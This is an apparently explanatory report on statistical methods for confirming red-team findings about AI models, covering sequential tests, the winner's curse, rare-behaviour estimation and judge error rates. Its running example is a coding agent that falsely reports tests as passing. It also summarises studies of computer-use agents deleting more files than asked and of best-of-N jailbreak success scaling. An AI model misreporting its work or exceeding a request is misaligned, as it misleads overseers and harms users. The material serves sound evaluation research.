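A 20% rate of false reports with the slow test command doesn't show that the slow command causes them, because the agent might make them just as often with a fast one. Suppose the investigator interleaves 30 trials of each and gets 6 false reports with the slow command and none with the fast one.

Fisher's exact test takes the six hits as given. If the command made no difference, they would be a random draw from the 60 trials, and the chance that all six came from the slow-command group would be (30/60) × (29/59) × (28/58) × (27/57) × (26/56) × (25/55), or 1.2%. This is the p-value, the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no real difference. Because it is below the conventional limit of 5%, the investigator can conclude that the slow command raises the rate. The calculation counts only differences in the predicted direction,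 so the investigator has to name that direction before the runs. One false report in the fast-command group would have raised the p-value to 5.1%, just over the limit.

That sensitivity to a single trial is a sign that the experiment is too small. Its power is the chance of getting a p-value below 5% when the effect is real, and it depends on the two true rates. If they are 20% and 2%, 30 trials in each condition give a power of 56%, so an investigator who is right about the cause would fail to show it almost half the time. With 40 trials per condition, the power is 76%, and with 50 it is 88%.

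Fisher's test is also stricter than necessary. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on it are too wide in small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian comparison. The investigator draws a few thousand values from each condition's Beta distribution and counts how often the slow-command rate is higher. With 6 hits in 30 against 1 in 30, the distributions are Beta(7, 25) and Beta(2, 30), and the slow-command rate is higher in about 97% of draws. An investigator could describe the same data as just missing significance under Fisher's test or as 97% likely to show a real difference under the Bayesian comparison, which is a good reason to choose the method before seeing the counts.

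A failed comparison doesn't invalidate the finding. If the fast command had produced 5 false reports in 30, the behaviour would still be real, but the investigator would have to look for another cause.

### Why checking after every trial breaks ordinary intervals

Ordinary statistical tests and confidence intervals assume that the investigator fixed the number of trials in advance. Their error rates are wrong if the investigator instead checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as they are convincing, which is tempting with a paid API.

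Suppose again that the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts and that the agent never makes a false report. After each trial, the investigator calculates the probability of getting at least this many hits from the judge's errors alone, and announces a confirmed finding if it is 5% or less. One hit in the first two trials is enough (4.0%), as are two in the first 18 (5.0%) or three in the first 41 (4.9%). Any one of these tests would be sound on its own, but the investigator uses all of them, which raises the chance of a false confirmation within 41 trials to about 10%, twice the stated 5%.

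If a tester checks the p-value after every trial, the chance of a false confirmation keeps growing as trials are added. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* that someone who checks continuously and never gives up is certain to reject a true hypothesis eventually. Confidence intervals have the same problem. Hsu and Shekhar (2026) explain in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* that a fixed-time 95% interval has its stated coverage only at a number of queries chosen beforehand.

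One remedy is to plan a few checks and apply a stricter standard at each. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) adapts this method, called group sequential testing, from clinical trials. The paper uses a rule by Pocock that applies the same critical value at every check, chosen to keep the overall error rate at 5%. With five checks, the p-value cutoff at each is about 1.6%. The investigator can stop if, for example, the rate is clearly above or below some threshold, or a meaningful result has become unlikely.

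In their experiments, Arviv and colleagues first looked at the data after 600 samples and then after every 100 more. Their test statistic also relies on the normal approximation, which is reasonable with that many samples but not for thirty reruns of one prompt. Small confirmation runs need a method that uses exact probabilities from the first trial.

### Wald's sequential probability ratio test

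Abraham Wald published such a method in 1945. The investigator chooses two rates in advance. One, p0, is low enough that the finding wouldn't be worth pursuing, perhaps because judge errors alone could produce it. The other, p1, is high enough to matter. The investigator also chooses α, the acceptable chance of confirming the finding when the true rate is p0, and β, the acceptable chance of dropping it when the true rate is p1.

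After each trial, the investigator updates a running total that compares how well the two rates fit the results so far. A hit adds ln(p1/p0), and a miss adds ln((1 − p1)/(1 − p0)), which is negative. The investigator confirms the finding when the total reaches ln((1 − β)/α), drops it when the total falls to ln(β/(1 − α)), and otherwise runs another trial.

With p0 = 0.02, p1 = 0.20 and both error rates at 5%, a hit adds 2.30, a miss subtracts 0.20, and the bounds are +2.94 and −2.94. Here is a hypothetical run of the bug-fixing scenario.

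| Trials | Result | Change | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 to 3 | Three misses | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| 4 | Hit | +2.30 | 1.69 |
| 5 to 8 | Four misses | −0.81 | 0.88 |
| 9 | Hit | +2.30 | 3.18 |

The total passes 2.94 on the ninth trial, so the investigator confirms the finding and stops. If every trial had missed, the total would have fallen from −2.84 after 14 trials to −3.04 after 15, ending the test.

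The bounds translate into counts, so the investigator doesn't have to compute logarithms during the session. The investigator confirms the finding after two hits within 10 trials, three within 22, or four within 34. They drop it after 15 trials with no hits, 27 with only one, or 40 with only two.

A fixed plan with similar error rates would take 30 trials and confirm the finding if three or more were hits. Wald's test averages about 12 trials if the true rate is 20% and about 19 if it is 2%. Its actual error rates are slightly lower than planned, at roughly 2% for false confirmations and 5% for missed findings, because the hit that confirms a finding usually takes the total well past the upper bound.

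*AgentAssay* (2026) uses the same test to check whether a software agent's pass rate has dropped from 90% to 80%. With α = 5% and β = 10%, it gives about 109 trials for the fixed plan. For the sequential test, it gives an average of 52 trials if the pass rate is still 90% and 34 if it has dropped to 80%. The 34 looks too low. Wald's standard approximation gives an average of about 54 trials in either case, which is still only half as many as the fixed plan needs.

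No test with the same error rates takes fewer trials on average at p0 or p1, but this result doesn't cover the rates in between. At a true rate of 8%, the example above takes about 25 trials on average, and about one run in ten takes 50 or more. The test confirms the finding a little less than half the time at that rate. An investigator on a tight budget should set a maximum beforehand, perhaps 40 trials, and report the result as undecided if the total is still between the bounds at that point.

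The choice of p1 matters even more. Fifteen straight misses are good evidence against a rate of 20% but poor evidence against 5%, which would produce them 46% of the time. An investigator who cares about a 5% rate has to set p1 to 5%. If p0 stays at 2%, the test then takes about 180 trials on average when the true rate is 5%.

### Stopping at any time

Wald's error rates hold only if the investigator follows the plan. E-values let the investigator depart from it, for example by stopping when the money runs out or resuming a week later because a colleague has doubts.

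An e-value works like the winnings from a bet. The investigator starts with a stake of 1 and bets against the claim that p is at most 2%. Using the rates from the last example, a hit multiplies the stake by 0.20/0.02 = 10, and a miss multiplies it by 0.80/0.98 = 0.816. If p is exactly 2%, the average multiplier is 0.02 × 10 + 0.98 × 0.816 = 1, so no stopping rule can make the bet profitable on average. If p is below 2%, the bet loses on average. By Ville's inequality, if the claim is true, the chance that the stake ever reaches 1/α is at most α. For α = 5%, the investigator can reject the claim as soon as the stake reaches 20, no matter how many times they have checked the results.

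In the nine-trial run above, the stake falls to 0.54 after three misses, rises to 5.4 with the first hit, falls to 2.4, and reaches 24 with the second hit. The multipliers are those in Wald's test before taking logarithms. The simplest e-process (a stake tracked over time) that Zhou and colleagues use is the same kind of likelihood ratio. Unlike Wald's test, this method has no lower bound. The investigator can give up at any point without affecting the 5% guarantee, but the method has no rule for when giving up is reasonable.

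A badly chosen bet can also waste queries. If the true rate is 5%, a bet designed for a rate of 20% tends to shrink the stake, even though the claim that p is at most 2% is false. The investigator can avoid this by dividing the initial stake among bets designed for many different rates.

A confidence sequence extends the idea from one claim to all possible rates. Hsu and Shekhar define it as a series of intervals, one after each trial, that have a stated probability, such as 95%, of all containing the true rate at once. The investigator makes a separate bet against every possible rate m and keeps the rates whose bets haven't reached 20. If the investigator spreads each stake evenly over all the alternatives, the calculation is simple for reruns of one prompt. After h hits in n trials, the interval contains every m for which the binomial probability of exactly h hits, C(n, h) × m^h × (1 −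 m)^(n − h), is greater than 1/(20(n + 1)). Here C(n, h) is the number of ways to choose h trials out of n.

For 3 hits in 10, this gives 4% to 73%, compared with 11% to 60% for the Wilson interval. For 30 hits in 100, it gives 17% to 46%, compared with 22% to 40%. The range is wider because it allows the investigator to stop at any time, so an investigator who is sure to run exactly 30 trials has no reason to use it.

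Zhou and colleagues use e-processes for a harder problem, testing the claim that a system performs acceptably on every sizeable group of inputs when the tester may choose each new group based on earlier results. They report that their method sometimes reaches a conclusion with as few as 20 observations. But rejecting the claim shows only that some group has a problem, not how often any one prompt produces it, so the investigator would still need confirmation runs to estimate p.

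Being able to stop at any time doesn't protect against repeats that depend on one another. If ten trials in one session all go to the same faulty server, counting each as a separate bet overstates the evidence. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* (Wang, 2026), a study of how models read financial charts, includes an e-process for paid APIs that accounts for blocks of dependent trials and makes stopping decisions by episode. A red-teamer could similarly make one bet per session.

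### How much of the reported savings carries over

Several papers from 2026 report large savings from stopping early, but mostly for benchmarks with hundreds or thousands of different questions. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten such evaluations, notes that the savings depend on difficulty and that reliable early stopping needs a valid sequential rule.

Arviv and colleagues used results from 206 models on a leaderboard of image and text tasks. Stopping once the interval extended no more than 2.5 percentage points either side of the score cut the number of samples by 80%. Stopping when extra samples added little precision cut it by 44%. These figures depend on the size of the original benchmark, since a test set far larger than necessary has many samples that can be dropped. A red-teamer who had planned only 30 trials can't drop 80% of them and keep the same precision.

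The UK AI Security Institute's tool, optstop, has the same limitation. It stops sampling once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough (Pilditch, 2026, *Knowing When to Stop*). In nine tests, most with 200 items run ten times each, it would have removed 57% to 97% of the planned trials and changed the final scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. For yes-or-no results, the average reduction in trials was 73%. But the tool's overall estimate combines all 200 items. A single prompt with an occurrence rate of 10% would need roughly 680 trials to reach an interval as narrow as the one in those tests (five percentage points wide, at 97% probability).

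When a behaviour is rare, a long run of misses can narrow the interval so much that a rule based on width stops just before the first hit. Pilditch guards against this by having optstop treat the interval as five times wider than it is when the estimated rate is below 1%. None of the nine tests had a rate low enough to trigger this safeguard, so Pilditch checked it separately.

Sources disagree about whether a rule like this is safe. *CELEUS* (2026) and Hsu and Shekhar both warn that an interval without an anytime guarantee can lose its coverage when its width is used to decide when to stop. Pilditch reports that the shortened runs gave nearly the same scores as the full ones, which is reassuring for averages over a large benchmark. The warning deserves more weight for thirty reruns of one prompt, because a single early hit or miss can change the stopping point.

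*CELEUS* builds its intervals from e-processes and reaches a target precision with 54% to 62% fewer evaluated samples than the methods it compares against. A sample counts as evaluated once someone has obtained a correct label or a judgment for it. The target model answers every question in the pool beforehand, and the method uses those answers to choose which samples to evaluate. This would help a red-teamer whose main expense is human judging, but it saves no queries to the target model.

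Hsu and Shekhar reduce queries by using earlier models' results on the same questions to predict which ones will be most informative, but choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes did better than their adaptive rules. A new red-team finding has no earlier results to use, and when every trial repeats the same prompt, there are no questions to choose between, so any saving has to come from the stopping rule.

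## Why do findings weaken or vanish when they are rerun?

A tester who tries hundreds of prompts follows up the few that produced something striking. That choice makes reruns look weaker than the discovery, even if the target model, the judge and the harness all work perfectly. After a single trial, the tester can't tell which of the chosen prompts produce the behaviour often and which produce it rarely but happened to do so that time.

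### The winner's curse

Suppose a tester tries 1,000 versions of the bug-fixing scenario once each. In 20 of them, the agent gives a false test report 50% of the time. In the other 980, it does so 1% of the time. On average, the 50% scenarios produce 10 false reports and the 1% scenarios produce 9.8. The tester has about 20 findings, and about half of them come from scenarios that produce a false report only 1% of the time.

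Each of these findings has an observed rate of 100% because it showed the behaviour in its only trial, but their true rates average about 26%. When the tester reruns them, the behaviour will seem to have weakened and many findings will seem to have vanished, although the agent has not changed.

In an A/B test, a company tries several versions of something on different customers and adopts the one with the best average. That average is high partly because of luck, so it overstates how well the version will do later. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and *Valuing Winners* (Berman, Zhang and Zhao, 2026) analyses it for randomized experiments such as A/B tests.

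Running each prompt several times reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. If a tester runs 50 prompts ten times each, and all 50 have a true rate of 10%, the prompt with the most hits will average 3.5 hits in ten runs. A tester who reports only that prompt will claim a rate of 35% on average.

Berman and colleagues distinguish two errors in interpreting such a number. Suppose the top prompt showed the behaviour in 60% of trials but has a true rate of 30%, while another prompt has the highest true rate in the batch, 40%. The 60% figure overestimates the chosen prompt's true rate by 30 points, which they call the selective winner's curse. It overestimates the highest true rate in the batch by 20 points, which they call the global winner's curse. The 10-point difference is the regret, the amount by which the chosen prompt's true rate falls below the highest. An investigator confirming a finding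 wants to know how often the chosen prompt produces the behaviour, so the selective winner's curse is the error to avoid.

The simplest remedy is to choose the winner with one set of data and estimate its rate with another. Confirmation runs provide the second set through fresh trials. In the screening example, suppose the tester runs each finding five more times and keeps it if the behaviour appears at least twice.

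| True occurrence rate | Scenarios tried | Expected findings after one trial | Expected findings kept after five more |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 20 | 10 | 8.1 |
| 1% | 980 | 9.8 | 0.01 |

The rule keeps 81% of findings whose behaviour occurs in 50% of trials and 0.1% of those whose behaviour occurs in 1%, and it takes about 100 extra trials. Requiring only one hit in five would keep 97% and 5%, or an average of 9.7 and 0.5 findings per search. The looser rule keeps one or two additional common behaviours per search but lets through about one rare behaviour every two searches.

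### Why the discovery trial stays out of the estimate

If the tester counts the original discovery as one of the two required hits, a finding needs only one new hit to pass. The share of 1% findings that pass then rises from 0.1% to 4.9%.

Counting the discovery as a trial also inflates the estimated rate. If a behaviour occurs 1% of the time, the discovery plus five fresh trials gives an average estimate of 17.5%. If it occurs 50% of the time, the average estimate is 58%. More trials reduce the error slowly when the behaviour is rare. Even with 100 fresh trials, counting the discovery doubles the average estimate for a 1% behaviour, to 2%.

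Confirmation can itself create a smaller winner's curse. A behaviour with a true rate of 20% passes the two-in-five rule about 26% of the time, and when it does, its average observed rate is 45%. This happens because the investigator, even with fresh trials, has again kept only the high results. An investigator who needs the rate as well as the verdict should run another batch after the finding passes. Berman and colleagues warn that correcting for bias usually makes an estimate more variable. A small batch has the same drawback, since five new trials give an unbiased but very uncertain estimate.

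### Testing many findings

Each confirmation test has some chance of passing a finding that isn't real, so the chance of at least one false confirmation grows with the number of such findings tested. If each test has a 5% false-confirmation rate, a tester who checks 20 artefacts has a 64% chance of confirming at least one. At that rate, four confirmed findings out of five tested are good evidence, but four out of 80 is the number to expect if none of them were real. Anyone who reports confirmed findings should therefore also report how many they tested.

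The share of confirmed findings that are false depends on how many of the candidates were real. Suppose 10 of 100 candidates are real, and a test confirms 80% of the real ones and 5% of the false ones. On average, it confirms 8 real findings and 4.5 false ones, so about a third of the confirmed findings are false.

The Bonferroni correction, a standard method, divides the acceptable error rate by the number of tests. For 20 findings, it lowers the limit for each from 5% to 0.25%. If the judge wrongly flags 2% of clean transcripts, confirming a finding then takes five hits in 30 trials instead of three. But the chance of confirming a behaviour with a true rate of 20% falls from 96% to 74%. A tester who can tolerate a few false confirmations might keep the 5% limit and rerun whatever passes.

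A wider search has the same effect. If the tester tries 10,000 scenarios instead of 1,000 and still only 20 have a rate of 50%, the 1% scenarios produce about 100 findings instead of ten. About five of those 100 then pass the rule of one hit in five, alongside 9.7 common ones. Only 0.1 of the 100 pass the two-hit rule.

### A rerun study of computer-use agents

Real reruns show a similar drop. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms*, Jones, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied computer-use agents, which operate a desktop by reading screenshots, clicking and typing. They looked for ordinary, harmless requests that led an agent to do damage, such as deleting more files than the user wanted. For each starting request, their software tried up to ten wordings, stopping early if a run met one threshold for harm and another for how realistic and harmless the request was. Every successful wording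 had therefore already produced a harmful run before anyone tested whether the harm would recur.

To check whether these were flukes, Jones, Zhang and colleagues took 152 successful cases from one agent, Claude 4.5 Haiku, and reran each instruction five times. A language model judged every run. The researchers counted 87.5% of the cases as reproducible, meaning that at least one of the five runs showed harm. Harm appeared in 57.6% of the individual runs.

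They conclude that the behaviours are systemic vulnerabilities rather than random errors. The 57.6% figure supports that conclusion better than the 87.5% figure, which uses the lenient "at least one in five" rule. A behaviour that occurs in 13% of runs passes that rule half the time. If the judge wrongly flagged 10% of clean runs, a behaviour that never happened would pass 41% of the time.

The cases also differed a great deal. If all 152 had an occurrence rate of 57.6%, only about two would have gone five runs without harm, but 19 did. The average therefore covers some instructions that nearly always cause harm and others that rarely do, so an investigator choosing one for deeper analysis would need that instruction's own count of harmful runs.

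The study's 152 cases cover one agent and eight underlying tasks, so they are far from independent. The judge was also imperfect. Three people reviewed 166 runs that it had flagged during the original search, and their majority verdict upheld 79.5%. If the same share of the rerun hits were correct, the single-run rate would be about 46%. This correction is rough because the reviewed runs came from the search rather than the reruns, and some were from a different model.

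### When the behaviour never recurs

No number of misses can prove that a rate is zero, but they do put a limit on it. The upper 95% limit is the rate at which (1 − p)^n, the chance of n misses in a row, falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05) ≈ −3.

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives the rule of three, p ≈ 3/n. Any rate above the limit would have produced at least one hit more than 95% of the time.

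| Trials with no hits | Exact upper 95% limit | Rule of three |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 45% | 60% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 10% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |

The exact limit for ten trials is slightly lower than the 28% from the Wilson interval because the rule of three puts all of its 5% error on one side.

The 19 computer-use cases that never recurred were each rerun five times, which rules out only harm rates above 45%. Some of those instructions could still cause harm in one run out of four. For others, the original finding may have been a judging error.

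A tester who knows something about the mix of prompts can use it to interpret a miss. In the screening example, about 0.3 of the 10 findings with a 50% rate will miss five times in a row, as will about 9.3 of the 9.8 findings with a 1% rate. A finding that fails to recur in five trials therefore has about a 97% chance of being a 1% behaviour. The agent did make the false report, so the finding is better described as "rare" than "false". With a fallible judge, some of these findings would be false too, and the investigator would have to check the original transcript because more clean reruns can't show whether a finding is rare or false.

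People also read too much into a few harmless runs of a control condition. Jones, Zhang and colleagues ran the original wording of each task five times and kept only tasks with no harmful runs, which they describe as having a "0% baseline harm rate". But five harmless runs don't establish a rate of zero, because a task whose original wording causes harm 10% of the time passes this check 59% of the time. If the software then ran that unchanged wording ten times, it would have a 65% chance of getting at least one harmful run, so some "successes" could have come from the extra attempts rather than the rewording.

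This probably doesn't explain most of the results. With Claude 4.5 Haiku, 14 of the 16 operating-system tasks passed the check, which would be very unlikely if baseline rates were typically 20%. Reruns of the successful instructions were harmful more than half the time. The check is good evidence that baseline rates were usually low, but not that any particular task had a rate of zero.

### Why one in a thousand can matter

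A failure too rare to show up in 100 reruns can still happen regularly once many people use the model. Suppose the false test report occurs in one session in 1,000. If users start a million sessions like the tester's every day, the agent will give about 1,000 false reports a day. If only one in 10,000 of those million sessions resembles the scenario, there will be about one false report every ten days. Predicting the number of failures therefore requires knowing how often the situation arises as well as the occurrence rate. Severity also matters, since a false test report every ten days may be tolerable when a deleted customer database at the same rate wouldn't be.

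*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a million queries a day, each with at least a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful output. That averages at least one harmful output a day. If the chance is exactly one in a million, a given day has about a 63% chance of at least one, because some days have none and others have several.

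An investigator needs about 3,000 trials without a hit to show with 95% confidence that a rate is below one in 1,000. Several groups have tried to estimate such low rates with fewer trials by using information from other prompts or by changing how they sample.

### SABER: predicting many attempts from a few

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) present a method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. It is meant to predict what share of a set of harmful requests would succeed at least once if an attacker tried each request N times, using a much smaller number of attempts, n.

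Treating each request's observed success rate as its true rate in the best-of-k formula gives misleading predictions for requests with no successes. After 100 failures, the predicted chance of success is zero for any number of further attempts, but by the rule of three the true rate could be as high as 3%. Even at a rate of 0.3%, 1,000 attempts would have a 95% chance of at least one success.

SABER instead assumes that the success rates of the requests follow a Beta distribution. This distribution describes how rates vary across prompts, whereas the Beta distributions in the last section described an investigator's uncertainty about one prompt. It has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is below 1 and β is above 1, most rates lie close to zero and a few are much higher.

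The software finds the α and β that make the observed counts most likely. The probability that a request succeeds k times in n attempts is C(n, k) × B(k + α, n − k + β) / B(α, β), where B is the beta function. Because the fit uses counts rather than percentages, it treats 0 in 10 as weaker evidence than 0 in 100.

The prediction follows from averaging (1 − θ)^N, the chance that N attempts all fail, over the fitted distribution of success rates θ. For large N, the average is close to a constant times N^(−α). The constant cancels when the investigator compares two numbers of attempts:

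share with no success after N ≈ share with no success after n × (n/N)^α.

Suppose 75% of requests have succeeded at least once within 100 attempts, and α is 0.37. Going to 1,000 attempts multiplies the remaining 25% by (100/1,000)^0.37, or 0.43, which leaves about 11%, so the predicted success rate is 89%. In the configuration where Feng and colleagues fitted this α, their average prediction was 89.4%, the obvious approach predicted 77.2%, and the measured rate was 92.6%.

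A larger α means faster growth. With ten times as many attempts, 69% of the unsuccessful requests remain unsuccessful when α = 0.16, but only 10% do when α = 0.99. The paper's remark that a small α indicates rapid growth contradicts its formula.

#### How well the predictions held up

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, using two target models, two judges and three ways of generating attempts, for 12 configurations. They collected 10,000 attempts for every request in each configuration. They then drew 100 attempts per request at random and used only these to predict the success rate after 1,000 attempts. Over five repetitions, the average prediction missed the measured rate by a mean of 1.66 percentage points across the 12 configurations, compared with 12.04 points for the obvious approach.

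A hundred attempts at each of the 159 requests is still 15,900 attempts per configuration. Smaller samples also gave fairly accurate predictions. In one configuration, ten attempts per request predicted the rate after 50 attempts to within 0.25 points, while the obvious approach was off by almost 23. Cutting the number of requests to 40, with 100 attempts each, raised the average error to only 2.9 points.

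The Beta distribution was an acceptable fit in nine of the 12 configurations. Two others failed the statistical checks, and one was marginal and had the largest prediction error, about six points. Nine of the 12 predictions were too low, so the method tended to underestimate risk. The distribution also assumes that every request will eventually succeed. If a filter always blocks certain requests, the true curve levels off below 100%. Feng and colleagues offer a version that allows for a share of requests that never succeed, but a small sample can hardly distinguish those from requests that succeed once in 10,000 attempts. They checked predictions only up to 1,000 attempts, on one set of requests and two inexpensive models.

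#### What this offers for a single finding

SABER predicts how a set of requests will behave as a whole and doesn't identify which ones will eventually succeed. But its fitted distribution can also correct the estimated success rate for one prompt. After k hits in n trials, the updated distribution for that prompt is Beta(α + k, β + n − k). With α = 0.37 and β = 2.14, from the configuration above, one hit in one trial gives a mean estimate of 39%, compared with a raw hit rate of 100%. Five misses after that lower the estimate to 16%.

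The discovery trial can count in this calculation because the fitted distribution already allows for the many prompts that rarely succeed. This works only if the tester kept the results for every prompt, including the uninteresting ones, and the finding came from the same kind of prompt as the rest. A tester who freely changed the wording until something happened has no such set of results to fit a distribution to, and should leave the discovery trial out.

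### Other ways to estimate rare behaviours

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small test to forecast how often the worst prompt in a large deployment will produce a given behavior. They estimate this rate for every prompt in the test, then look at how the highest rates grow as the number of prompts increases. They assume that the distribution has a Gumbel tail, which implies that each tenfold increase in the number of prompts multiplies −ln p by about the same factor, where p is the worst prompt's rate.

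Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has a rate of 0.1%, and the worst in 1,000 has a rate of 1%. If p is the rate, −ln p has fallen from 6.9 to 4.6, which is two thirds of its earlier value. Multiplying by two thirds again for each further tenfold increase in prompts gives a rate of about 4.6% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 13% for the worst in 100,000. In practice, the method fits a line to the ten highest rates in the test.

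Jones, Tong and colleagues used between 100 and 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. Their forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted all the rates rather than only the highest. The average error was still about a factor of 50, so some forecasts must have been far off.

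Most of these tests read the probability of one specified answer directly from the model, which many paid APIs don't allow. In a smaller experiment, the researchers estimated the rates by sampling at least 100 answers to each of 10,000 prompts, or at least a million answers in total. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the highest rate would exceed 50%. When the ten highest estimates are chosen from sampled data, some will also be high by luck, an effect known as the winner's curse. The researchers also assume that the deployment will contain the same kinds of prompts as the test.

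Angell and colleagues estimate the rate of harmful answers for one prompt at a time, which is closer to what an investigator needs when a finding has vanished. They use importance sampling, altering the target model's internal activations so that normally rare harmful answers become common. They then weight each harmful answer by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. For instance, if 250 of 500 altered answers are harmful and each is 5,000 times less likely under the original model, the estimate is (250/500) × (1/5,000), or one in 10,000.

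On harmful requests and on tests of flattery and invented facts, this method gave estimates close to those from ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It can estimate a rate near one in 10,000 from 500 samples, while ordinary sampling would have only about a 5% chance of finding at least one hit in that many. But the method requires access to the model's activations and token probabilities, so it works on open-weight models and not through an ordinary paid API.

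It also inherits the judge's mistakes. Angell and colleagues checked it against 10,000 ordinary samples per request, in which Llama-3.1-8B gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. A judge that wrongly flags one clean answer in 10,000 has a 63% chance of at least one false hit in that many samples. When the behaviour is as rare as the judge's errors, an automatic count can't establish its rate, so a person has to read the hits.

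*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati et al., 2026) describes RareTrap, a method that needs only the target model's answers and divides a rare event into several more common ones. To estimate how often a prompt leads to an extremely long answer, RareTrap first runs a batch of random prompts and keeps, say, the 10% with the longest answers, which sets a length cutoff. It makes small changes to those prompts and accepts a change only if the answer is still above the cutoff. It then raises the cutoff and repeats. If three rounds each keep 10%, and 20% of the last batch passes the length that counts as extreme, the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or one in 5,000.

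Eshra and colleagues tested 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and report estimates from as few as 200 evaluations. The software creates an artificial distribution of prompts by turning random points into sequences of tokens. The estimates depend on that distribution, and the researchers caution against reading them as rates in real use. The target model runs without random sampling, so the probability describes variation between prompts, not between reruns of one prompt.

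RareTrap needs a severity score that rises gradually, such as the length of the answer. A false test report is usually either present or absent, so there are no intermediate values for the software to use. A judge's ten-point score might supply them, but only if prompts that score 5 are closer to producing a 10 than lower-scoring prompts are.

If a prompt sent to a paid API triggers a yes-or-no behaviour once in 1,000 runs on average, measuring that rate takes thousands of reruns. An investigator who can't afford them can report the original transcript, the number of reruns without the behaviour, and the upper limit those reruns place on its rate.

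## Could the judge or the test set-up have produced the finding?

Running new trials helps rule out a chance result, but any fault in the judge or the harness will affect those trials too. An investigator has to check the judge and the harness separately, then use a control condition to learn whether the suspected cause makes any difference.

### Judge errors when the behaviour is rare

The table shows the expected results for 1,000 transcripts if a judge flags 90% of real occurrences (its sensitivity, or true-positive rate) and 5% of clean transcripts (its false-positive rate).

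| True occurrence rate | Real occurrences flagged | Clean transcripts flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 180 | 40 | 18% |
| 5% | 45 | 47.5 | 51% |
| 1% | 9 | 49.5 | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.9 | 50 | 98% |

In the bottom row, nearly every finding is an error, even though the judge grades 95% of the transcripts correctly. Trying each prompt many times makes this worse. Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) point out in *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* that every extra attempt gives the judge another chance to misgrade a failure as a success.

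If the investigator knows both error rates, they can correct the observed rate by solving Chouldechova and colleagues' formula for the true rate, which gives

p = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate).

If the judge flags 8% of trials, the corrected rate is (0.08 − 0.05)/(0.90 − 0.05), or about 3.5%. In 100 trials, about three of the eight flags would be correct and the other five would be mistakes.

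The corrected figure is uncertain. Eight flags in 100 trials have a 95% Wilson interval of 4% to 15%, and applying the formula to both ends gives a range from zero (the formula returns −1%) to about 12%. So these 100 trials don't show that the behaviour happens at all. With 80 flags in 1,000 trials, the range is 1.7% to 5.7%.

The judge's error rates are also estimates. If its false-positive rate is 2%, an observed rate of 8% implies a true rate of 6.8%, but if its false-positive rate is 8%, the true rate is zero. An investigator who read 100 clean transcripts and found that the judge had flagged five of them couldn't tell which case applied, because the interval for 5 in 100 runs from 2% to 11%.

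The investigator also cannot safely borrow a judge's error rates from another study. Beyer and colleagues scored about 5.3 million responses with two widely used judges and found that the measured success rates differed by up to 25% for particular attacks and up to 24% across models. They recommend checking the judge by hand on about 100 examples for each new attack or defence.

When the judge flags only a few transcripts, it is easier to read them all. Reading eight takes an hour or two and requires no queries to the target model. Reading flagged transcripts won't reveal occurrences that the judge missed, and reading a random sample of unflagged ones probably won't either if the behaviour is rare. A better test of the judge's sensitivity is to give it transcripts known to contain the behaviour, for example from a model whose system prompt tells it to misreport tests.

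Gupta and colleagues tested the whole Bloom pipeline in a similar way. They wrote ten system prompts that each gave a model a different quirk, hid them from the judge, and compared the results with those of the ordinary model. Bloom separated the two versions for nine of the ten quirks. The exception was self-promotion, and they read the transcripts and found that the ordinary model promoted itself about as often as the altered one. However, planted behaviour may be more blatant than natural behaviour, so a test like this can overstate a judge's sensitivity.

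### Agreement with people and with itself

Gupta and colleagues checked Bloom's judge against human opinion by labelling 40 transcripts by hand, covering 12 behaviours, and having 11 models score the same transcripts. Claude Opus 4.1's scores correlated most strongly with the human scores (Spearman correlation of 0.86), followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's (0.75). Both had an advantage because the researchers had refined the judge's instructions around these two models' mistakes.

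Spearman correlation compares rankings, so it doesn't show whether the judge's scores fall on the correct side of a cutoff. A judge that scored every transcript two points too high would rank them perfectly and still flag too many at Bloom's threshold of 7. Gupta and colleagues therefore also sorted the scores into low, medium and high, and found that Opus 4.1's scores matched people's best in the low and high groups. The few large disagreements involved jargon-heavy transcripts or borderline behaviour. This is good evidence that the judge is useful in general, but 40 transcripts spread over 12 behaviours can't establish a false-positive rate for any one behaviour. Even if 20 of those transcripts had been clean and the judge had flagged none of them, its overall false-positive rate could have been as high as 14%.

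They also had each judge score 50 transcripts five times. The Claude models, Sonnet 4 in particular, almost never changed their scores, while GPT-5's varied a good deal, especially without extended reasoning. In preliminary tests of Petri's judge, Anthropic found a correlation of 0.75 to 0.85 between two scorings of the same transcript. Anthropic considers some variation helpful in exploratory work because it makes a whole group of important transcripts less likely to get low scores, but in confirmation it only adds noise.

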